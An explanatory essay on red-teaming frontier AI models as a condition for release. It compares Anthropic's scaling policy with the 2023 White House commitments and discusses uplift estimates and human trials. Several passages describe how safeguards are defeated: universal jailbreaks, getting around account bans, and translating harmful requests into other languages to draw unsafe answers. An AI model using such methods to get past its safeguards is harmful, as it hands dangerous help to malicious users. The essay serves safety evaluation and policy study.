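# Expert red-teaming as a condition for releasing an AI model, compared with red-teaming as routine evaluation

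## How does a promise to red-team differ from a promise to withhold release?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to learn how it fails. In AI, people or programs try to make a model do what its developer wants to prevent. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The failure considered here is misuse, in which a model gives a malicious person real help, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks.

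A developer deploys a model by putting it into use. The developer can offer the model as a public chatbot, through an interface that other companies' software can query (an API), or through a service that lets customers train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). The developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run and alter the model.

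Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting dangerous help. The model learns in training to refuse certain requests. The developer may also add classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts or answers and block dangerous ones, along with monitoring, account bans and limits on access. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most dangerous questions in a domain, so an attacker does not need a new one for each question.

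A developer that promises to have experts attack its model before release keeps that promise by running the tests, whatever the experts find. If it also promises to withhold the model when the experts succeed, it must act on the result.

In routine evaluation, a developer tests every model, then records and reports the results, but no fixed consequence follows. A deployment gate is a rule, set before testing, that forbids releasing a model unless it meets a stated criterion. The same experts can run the same attacks for just as long under either arrangement, so a description of the testing alone does not show which one a developer has adopted.

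### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as a real intruder might. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise to that date. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) classifies AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of computer-security red-teaming.

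In this tradition, the red team reports its findings and the owner decides what to do about them. Majumdar and colleagues write that organisations need not address every risk their red teamers find, but warn that testing becomes only for show when nobody tracks the findings and checks the fixes. They add that red-teaming began as part of the process for approving a project, well before there was a finished product to attack. Even at that stage, it informed the decision but did not determine it.

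Expert red-teaming of language models began in the same way. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (26 July 2023) describes six months of work in which top biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours attacking and assessing the company's model. They used a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that covered the public product. They found that the model could sometimes produce sophisticated, accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert level, rarely in most of the areas they studied and more often in others. Anthropic also found that changes in training and classifier-based filters reduced the danger. It added these to its public model and briefed governments and other developers. This was serious testing by the standards of the time, and it led to real repairs, but the post does not specify a level of expert success at which Anthropic would have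 withheld a model.

### The 2023 clause on passing red-teaming

Eight weeks later, on 19 September, Anthropic (2023) wrote such a level down in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level begins at a capability threshold, a degree of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2.

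AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the set of safeguards for models that could substantially help with catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe by examples such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model's help is judged against the help a malicious person would have without it, such as search engines and textbooks. Uplift is the usual word for how much access to the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task above that baseline.

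Anthropic explained that complying with the higher levels would sometimes require more than following a procedure. It might require affirmative evidence that a model is safe. A structured argument of that sort, backed by evidence and tied to a stated use, is now called a safety case. Or it might require showing that red-teamers could not draw catastrophic risks out of the model, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". That phrase is the clearest early statement of the difference between promising a procedure and promising an outcome.

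The rule itself stands among the ASL-3 deployment measures under the heading "Successfully pass red-teaming". Its wording repays a slow reading.

The testers are "world-class experts collaborating with prompt engineers". The experts can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous, and the engineers know how to get a model to perform. In a note, Anthropic ruled out students and people with only general expertise in a broad domain, and it expected at least many dozens of hours of work per topic area. It also allowed controlled experiments, in which people about as skilled as real attackers attempt a task with or without the model, and the testers compare the two groups' success.

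The expert red-teamers attack "the deployment", meaning the product as users would meet it, with trained refusals and misuse detection switched on. The test for the capability threshold differs because it measures the model's knowledge and abilities regardless of its refusals. A model may therefore be dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards and still pass red-teaming, provided the safeguards hold. The experts are testing for residual misuse risk, which is the added risk of deliberate harm that remains despite the safeguards. Each form of deployment has to pass separately. Anthropic conceded that passing might be difficult or impossible for a release of weights, or of fine-tuning without moderation, because further training can remove the safeguards. The ASL-3 deployment measures also apply to use inside the company.

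The model passes only if the experts "fail to elicit" information whose sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail and frequency together reach a level that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse". A single alarming answer does not meet that description because, as Anthropic had explained in its July post, doing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. Release therefore depends on a null result, meaning that the testers did not find what they were looking for.

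The clause covers, at a minimum, cybersecurity and the causes of extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It does not cover bias, misinformation or other everyday harms.

The weak point is "significantly", which Anthropic did not quantify, and it described the passing result differently in different places. The standard for fine-tuning and released weights was "no practically important catastrophic misuse". The company wrote in a summary of its commitments that it would not deploy such models until thorough red-teaming "finds no risk of catastrophe". The bar was "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk" when Anthropic announced the policy. If an expert extracted a few correct details that would save a would-be attacker a week in the library, that could block the release under the strictest wording, but probably not under the wording of the clause.

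### What seven companies promised in July 2023

On 21 July, two months before that policy, the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public" reads like a promise about outcomes. Under it, the companies commit to internal and external security testing, partly by independent experts, before they release their systems, and to sharing information about risks.

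The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), follows the same pattern. It opens with a duty to make sure that products are safe, then defines that duty as testing systems, submitting them to external testing, assessing the risks and publishing the results. It commits companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", with significant attention to weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical equipment, self-replication, and societal risks such as discrimination. It comes closest to a condition for release in the commitment on public reports, which are to include the results of adversarial testing done to evaluate a model's "fitness for deployment". This implies that someone would judge fitness, but the text contains no standard for that judgement and no duty to hold back a model that fell short. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms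 Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) notes that it also lacked a common series of tests or benchmarks.

The promise to red-team was modest because it is hard to set a pass mark when nobody is sure what the test measures. The signatories acknowledged that red-teaming was still an open area of scientific inquiry and that weaknesses might survive even robust testing, so they also promised bounties or similar rewards for outsiders who reported flaws after release.

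The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that only caught up with the leaders had no obligations under it. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead applied to models more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced model. Both versions covered a wider range of harms than Anthropic's clause, which leaves out societal harms and binds only models past a capability threshold.

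Anthropic was bound by both promises at once. It had signed the July commitments, and in September it noted that its measures for level 2 overlapped substantially with them. Claude 2 was therefore subject to something close to routine evaluation, while the promise to withhold release would apply to a more dangerous successor.

### The five parts of a deployment gate

The two texts show that a promise to withhold release must contain more than a promise to test. Routine evaluation may consist only of a test, but a deployment gate also has a pass criterion fixed in advance, a consequence of failing, a person or body who decides, and a list of exceptions.

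| Part of a gate | White House commitments, July 2023 | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Internal and external red-teaming for major public releases within scope | Many dozens of hours per topic area, by specialists, with safeguards on |
| Pass criterion fixed in advance | None | Experts fail to obtain information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse |
| Consequence of failing | None; the company reports its results | No deployment of the ASL-3 model until it passes |
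| Who decides | Not stated | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance; no named judge of the test itself |
| Exceptions | None needed, since the text forbids no release | Vetted users; extreme emergency; amendment of the policy |

The criterion for withholding release has to come before the test, because people who have a launch date and have already seen the result can nearly always find grounds for calling it acceptable. In comments to the US standards institute NIST, the AI governance research organisation GovAI recommended that developers identify beforehand which evaluation results would mean that a model poses an unacceptable risk without further safeguards.

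The consequence in Anthropic's policy is a delay rather than a ban. The company committed to pausing the training of larger models, or delaying deployment, whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prepared for the British government, calls this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a delay, and to keep supplying customers in the meantime with models that had already passed. This provision may matter as much as the rest, since a company that cannot afford to wait will be tempted to interpret its criterion leniently.

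The policy does not assign anyone to rule on whether a particular group of experts succeeded or failed. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, makes sure that the company carries out its commitments, and reports to the board each quarter. The board also receives the evaluation results, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing the board. The lack of a named judge is a real gap because "significantly enables" is open to interpretation, and whoever interprets it decides whether the model is released.

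The exceptions are more explicit. Anthropic could give a small group of vetted users, such as cancer researchers, access to a model whose useful and dangerous abilities were inseparable. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, it could loosen the restrictions substantially after consulting governments and making its case in public as far as possible. The board could also change the policy after consulting the Trust, so long as the published text changed first. An Anthropic employee stressed this power of revision years later in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and the company has used it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Because revisions are public, the policy still constrains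 Anthropic somewhat, but less than the wording of any one version suggests.

### An invented example: a universal jailbreak after 40 hours

Suppose that a developer has trained a model whose knowledge of biology puts it past a capability threshold. The developer plans to release it on 1 June. In May four biosecurity specialists attack the finished product, safeguards on, with 60 hours each. After 40 hours one of them finds a universal jailbreak. (Developer, dates and numbers are all invented.)

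If the developer has promised only to test, the specialist writes up her finding, and the developer records it and decides how to respond. The engineers will probably want to repair the flaw, and the managers may well agree to delay the release until it is fixed. Or they may release the model on 1 June, mention the finding in the accompanying report and promise an update. Either choice keeps the promise to test.

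When release depends on red-teaming, reviewers next compare the finding with the release criterion by examining the answers the jailbreak extracts. If those answers are too vague or too often wrong to help anyone more than a textbook would, the deployment can still pass despite the jailbreak. If the jailbreak reliably produces accurate, detailed answers, the deployment fails and the 1 June date lapses, whatever the sales department has told customers.

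The developer can now repair the safeguards, for instance by retraining a classifier to recognise the attack. If the jailbreak works only through the fine-tuning service, the developer can drop that service and release the chatbot, provided the chatbot has passed on its own. It can also offer the model to a few vetted laboratories if its policy makes an exception for them.

After the developer repairs a product, the specialists have to red-team it again from scratch, because replaying the old attack shows only that that attack no longer works. Anthropic's 2023 text contains no separate rule on retesting, but the duty follows from the clause requiring the deployment to withstand thorough red-teaming, since a repaired deployment is a new one.

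The text also sets no limit on the number of attempts, so a developer can keep testing until the experts miss a flaw and the model passes. If each round has a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw of this kind, the rounds are independent, and repairs leave the flaw in place, the chance that at least one of three rounds misses it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, and further rounds bring that chance close to 100 per cent. Publishing every round, including the failures, would at least let outsiders see how the model came to pass.

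The length of the test matters in the same way. If the developer had paid for 30 hours per expert, the specialist would have stopped ten hours before she found the flaw, and the developer would have released the same flawed model on 1 June with a clean test result.

If a red-teamer finds the jailbreak two weeks after release instead of before it, Anthropic's 2023 policy calls for a prompt repair. The suggested deadline is half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur, so if an attacker would need 30 days to cause such harm with the jailbreak, the developer would have 15 days to fix it. The model can stay available during the repair, except in an extreme emergency that only restricting access can contain.

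## What counts as a meaningful residual misuse risk?

When a red-teamer gets a forbidden answer out of a model, reviewers have to decide how much it matters. Anthropic's 2023 clause lists five measures of the information obtained (sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail and frequency) but sets no scale for any of them. To apply it, reviewers need a way to grade answers, an idea of what an attacker could do without the model, and a rough estimate of how many people would try.

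### Why one forbidden answer is not enough

SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, describes biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies and received detailed responses on obtaining genetic material and modifying pathogens. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, recalled that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Experts told the newspaper that an attack would still take significant expertise.

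Relman and the companies could both be right about the same transcript, because an attacker has to complete many steps and a model's answer usually helps with one of them. Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that seven steps in sequence, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, leave less than a 1 per cent chance of overall success. If a model makes one of those steps certain, the overall chance only doubles, from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent.

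A model that helps a little with every step raises the risk more. If the chance of success at each of the seven steps rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to 2.8 per cent, more than three times what it was. Olvera concludes that the odds stay extremely low even when a model helps with some steps. That is true for any one attacker, but a threefold rise still matters if many people try, or if one success would kill thousands.

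Anthropic's 2023 policy describes two kinds of forbidden answer that a level 2 model may give without posing a significant risk. One is information that a search engine supplies about as well. The other is information that is hard to find elsewhere but the model gives too inconsistently to rely on. Anthropic judged that Claude 2 and similar models gave the first kind and sometimes the second.

### Turning five measures into a rubric

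A rubric tells graders what earns a low or high mark. The table shows how an expert might turn the five measures into a rubric. The questions and marks are illustrative, not Anthropic's own.

| Measure | Question for the grader | Low mark | High mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | Does the answer take specialist knowledge? | An introductory textbook covers it | Few people outside the specialty know it |
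| Accuracy | Is it right? | It contains an error that would ruin the work | An expert finds no important error |
| Usefulness | Does it remove an obstacle that stops real attackers? | It gives background facts | It solves a problem on which most attempts fail |
| Detail | Could someone act on it without filling gaps? | It describes the approach in general terms | It is complete enough to follow |
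| Frequency | How often does the model give answers this good? | Once in many attempts | On most requests |

An answer has to do well on all of these at once. A sophisticated and detailed answer with a fatal error may even set an attacker back. Graders can score a single answer on everything except frequency, which they can measure only across a set of requests. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and the user cannot tell the good answers from the bad, the chance of seven right answers in a row is about 8 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for a model that is right 95 per cent of the time.

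Anthropic faced this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The Stack's *claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes the company's findings that red-teamers noted "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway", but that the model also made critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors. A grader who looked only at the best answers would have judged the risk differently from one who followed the whole pathway.

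*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to a particular harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer each request, using any wording and any number of conversations, and submit the useful parts of its answers. A grader scores each submission from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give with its safeguards off.

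Clymer and colleagues also consider what red-teamers should know about the right answer. If testers do not know it and are penalized for each wrong submission, their position resembles that of a novice, who loses weeks by following bad advice. If the developer tells them the answer, they can spot the model's mistakes and press it to correct them, so the safeguards look weaker than a novice would find them. The paper's main example is a compromise in which testers do not know the answer but can submit repeatedly without penalty. The same model with the same safeguards would get a different score under each arrangement.

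### What a model knows and what a user can get

A 1 on that scale means that the safeguards made no difference. The answer may still be harmless, because a model that knows little about biology can get a 1 with a useless answer. The developer therefore has to measure separately what the model can do with its safeguards off.

The two measurements support different safety cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an inability case, which rests on the model's lack of the dangerous skill, from a control case, which rests on the measures that keep users from reaching a skill the model has. A developer whose model lacks the skill can make an inability case even if users can get past its safeguards. Once the model has the skill, the safety case depends on the safeguards, and the main evidence comes from red-teaming the finished product.

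Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its abilities, since refusals can hide knowledge the model has. Anthropic warned in 2023 that such refusals could produce false negatives. It also counted among a model's abilities any that someone could bring out with further work costing less than 1 per cent of the original training, because someone who stole the weights might do that work.

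### A formula for the added harm

Reviewers can combine the pieces in a simple product:

**added harm per year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × rise in their chance of success × harm per success**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to build a weapon with a model's help, and 2% of them get past the safeguards. The model's help raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point, and each success kills 10,000 people. That gives 100 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths a year.

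That figure is an average over rare events. Two people a year get real help, so the model adds 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every fifty years. A developer could sell this model for a decade without seeing an attack and still be imposing the risk.

Red-teaming provides evidence only about the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and that evidence is indirect. It shows whether skilled testers found a way through and how long they took. Using that time to estimate what share of real attackers would succeed requires assumptions about the attackers' skill and patience. If the testers find no way through, the share is hard to estimate for other reasons.

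The other terms need different evidence. Experimenters can estimate how much a model raises the chance of success by giving the model to some people and not to others. A developer would ask specialists in disease, chemistry or computer networks to estimate the harm per success.

The number of people who try is the hardest term to estimate. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks are extremely rare and that people with the motive seldom have the expertise. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that AI could give the ability to carry out such attacks to malicious but otherwise average people, of whom there may be many. If he is right, some people may try only because the model exists, and the number who try grows with the model's ability.

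Because the terms are multiplied, a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the result. With 10 people trying instead of 100, the example gives 20 deaths a year; with 1,000, it gives 2,000. Red-teaming would not narrow that range, but it can reveal a change just as large. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can use, the share of people who get past the safeguards rises from 2 per cent to nearly 100, and expected deaths rise from 200 to about 10,000 a year.

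The terms being multiplied are also connected. People who can defeat a company's safeguards are probably more capable than those who cannot, so the model's help may change their chances of success by more or less than it would for the average attacker. Estimating the risk separately for each kind of attacker would help account for this.

### How the baseline can reverse a verdict

The "rise" in the formula is measured against a baseline, for which Anthropic used search engines and textbooks in 2023. It let that baseline move if dangerous information became more widely available, and it accepted that better defences might also bring a model back down to level 2. But it refused to include other companies' language models in the baseline, to avoid a race to the bottom. It wrote that another model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

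Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, allows the company to argue that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If the company relies on such an argument when the industry's absolute level of risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough.

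Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success with search engines and textbooks, 1.9 per cent with a rival's model that is already freely available, and 2 per cent with the new model. Under the 2023 rule, which compares the new model with search engines and textbooks, the rise is one percentage point and the formula gives 200 deaths a year, as before. Measured against the rival's model, the rise is 0.1 percentage points and the formula gives 20 deaths a year. With the same red-team findings, a developer that had set its limit at 100 would withhold the model under the older baseline and release it under the newer one.

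The smaller figure is a fair estimate only of the lives the developer would save by holding this model back while the rival's stays available. The competitive argument has force, but every company can use it in turn. If ten successive releases each added a tenth of a point, each would pass at 20 deaths a year, and together they would add the 200 that the developer had considered unacceptable.

Version 3.4 of the policy partly protects against this drift. It requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. One of its capability thresholds also compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, a baseline that stays the same when rivals release new models.

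The companies were also making an argument about the baseline when they told the New York Times that their chatbots' outputs reflect public information. The argument is weaker than it seems, because a fair baseline is what a person would actually find and understand in the time available, which may be far less than what is public. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio told Transformer that typing a question and getting the information synthesised is very different from searching for the pieces oneself and probably failing.

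### From hours of red-teaming to expected harm

Most safeguards take attackers time to get past, and some attackers will spend that time. The simple formula leaves this out, because in it an attacker either gets past the safeguards or does not. Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, build their model around the time attackers need.

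Red-teamers work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many each tester has fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. Account bans would interrupt the work, so the developer does not enforce them during this test. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds to their hours the time a separate team needed to get around a ban.

The developer then estimates the yearly risk as

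R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a success. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The developer works out *R* for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift. (In the printed equation for the world without the assistant, *p* is the curve for an unsafeguarded one. The paper's definitions make clear that this is a slip.)

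Red-teaming enters through one further equation:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r/Q* days to make *r* requests. *E(r)* is the extra time, in days, needed to get those requests past the safeguards. The attacker then has the same chance of success as with an unprotected model, but *E(r)* days later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

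This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the value of the delay. Each year, 100 people start an attempt, and each needs answers to 100 requests, at five a day. Anyone who finishes has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and anyone who gives up early has none. Each success kills 10,000 people. Without the assistant, there would be 0.005 successes a year.

| Safeguards | Days needed | People who last that long | Successes per year | Added deaths per year |
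|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 0.05 | 450 |
| A universal jailbreak takes ten days to find, then works every time | 30 | 40 | 0.04 | 350 |
| Each request takes half a day to get through | 70 | 10 | 0.01 | 50 |

A universal jailbreak is much worse than a series of separate ones because the attacker has to find it only once. In this example, an attacker who searches for ten days can then get nearly everything that an unprotected model would provide.

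Under Clymer and colleagues' rule, the developer does not deploy an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold *T*. This makes the scheme a deployment gate with a numerical threshold, whereas Anthropic's clause uses the word "significantly". The developer still has to choose *T*, which the mathematics does not determine. The developer also has to be careful with the baseline, which the paper describes as the existing level of risk if nobody deploys the assistant. A developer that includes rivals' assistants in that baseline has calculated a marginal risk, perhaps without noticing.

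The authors list six assumptions behind the uplift model and concede that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, which excludes Amodei's worry that AI will encourage more people to try. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

The attackers in the example are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The argument is much harder to make for harms that need only a few requests, because the safeguards have few chances to slow anyone down and the developer has little time to react. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that it is still generally better than no model. That seems right, mainly because someone who disputes the model's result has to say which input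 is wrong.

### What trials with people have found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory uplift trial, which compares people with and without models, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, 81 per cent of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet with AI tools blocked, or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers.

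For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a secure laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions each. They attempted five tasks that together served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

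The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the data are consistent with anything from a model cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to a model multiplying them by two and a half.

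Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its null result therefore rules out little more than an enormous effect.

Other measurements in the trial suggest a modest benefit from using models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks together, added afterwards, the researchers estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

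For the core sequence alone, the same analysis gives a factor of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Because 6.6 per cent of participants without models succeeded, that factor implies a rise of about two percentage points, though the data are consistent with anything from a fall of two to a rise of nine. In the earlier formula, a rise of two points would mean 400 expected deaths a year and a rise of nine would mean 1,800. These figures only show how loosely the best available trial constrains the term. They are not reliable estimates of deaths, because the tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the steps into one project.

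How long the poor results will hold depends partly on what caused them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that hands-on skill was part of the obstacle. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models also often gave plausible but wrong answers. An analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, likewise found frequent incorrect advice. Better models can correct these errors far more easily than they can teach hands-on skill.

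Written tests give more dramatic results. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. According to Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, novices with models scored 28 per cent, and recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices with models scored only about half as high as the models did alone. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because novices, unlike experts, often cannot recognise a wrong answer or work out what to ask next. An expert red-teamer may therefore extract much more from a model than most attackers would, which makes expert red-teaming a cautious test but a poor estimate of what a novice would gain.

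Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 measured planning and involved no laboratory work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. Anthropic says it chose the internet for comparison because that is the easiest alternative to access.

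A rubric of that kind gives partial credit, so it can capture progress that a count of finished projects would miss. But a plan that is good on paper may fail in practice, as the laboratory trial suggests many would. The groups were also small enough for one or two unusually able people to move the average noticeably. Most earlier published studies with people also left out laboratory work. Hong and colleagues note that they largely tested planning and finding information in text.

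Both trials compare access to a model with no access, so neither can support a claim about marginal risk. That would require comparing a group that has a rival's model with a group that has the new one. In the laboratory trial, participants could switch freely among three companies' products, so the result applies to the three products together.

Both also used models from 2025, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because they reveal so little either way. A developer deciding on a release today would have to rely on a wide interval measured on models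 less capable than its own.

### Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

What counts as a meaningful residual risk also depends heavily on whom the safeguards must stop. Version 3.4 sets separate thresholds for help with known weapons and help with new ones, and the two require different degrees of jailbreak resistance.

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
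| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model can do | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in developing a weapon that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
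| Resistance recommended for the whole industry | A strong case that jailbreakers cannot get round the safeguards reliably and sustainably | Even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |
| Anthropic's own plan | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first set | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses |

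The words "reliably" and "sustainably" are similar to the 2023 frequency measure. Someone who gets only one answer past the safeguards, or whose method stops working within days, has not defeated them in this sense.

The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial resemble the people in the non-novel column, so the trial is relevant there, but it has little bearing on a funded team that already has laboratory skills and lacks only a rare specialist's knowledge.

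The formula shows why such a team calls for stronger safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three teams try each year, half of them get past the safeguards, the model raises their chance of success by two percentage points, and a success kills a million people. The result is 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reduce that to the 200 in the earlier example, the safeguards would have to stop all but about one in 300 such teams. Red-teamers who imitate a student working alone could not show that the safeguards meet this standard.

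Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommended standard for non-novel weapons but does not guarantee it. It states no such expectation for novel weapons, but promises to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy proposals for detecting and responding to them. It recommends that the industry's protections withstand a well-resourced team, but does not commit to this itself for novel weapons.

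## How is an expert test set up, and does expertise matter?

Whoever sets up a red-teaming exercise decides what kind of attacker the testers imitate, how long the attack lasts and how much the attacker knows. Each decision can make the same product look safer or more dangerous.

*OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides a campaign into four steps. The developer picks testers to suit the questions it wants answered, decides which version of the model they get, gives them an interface and instructions, and turns their findings into data and repeatable tests.

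### Choosing the threat and the task

The first step depends on a threat model, a description of who might attack, why, by what route and with what consequences. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to write these descriptions with biosecurity experts and then work out which model abilities would raise each threat above the baseline. Anthropic acknowledged fundamental disagreements about every part of this work, including which threat models were right.

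At OpenAI, staff generally choose the initial topics, because they have seen the early test results and can guess where a new model will be stronger. Outside testers then refine or expand the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it put more weight on disinformation and bias. This is a sensible use of testers' limited time, but they don't test for harms that aren't on the list, so a clean result doesn't cover those harms.

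*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares this blind spot with one in cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. But when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, careless deployment and human procedure.

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with published weights. He gave it 75 harmful requests in English and counted no unsafe answers. He then used a program to translate the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and counted 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts, or 9.3 per cent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013). But another model judged the answers and no native speaker checked them, so some of the 35 may be grading errors. If even half are real, a developer that tested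 only in English would have reported no unsafe answers for a model that gives them in other languages.

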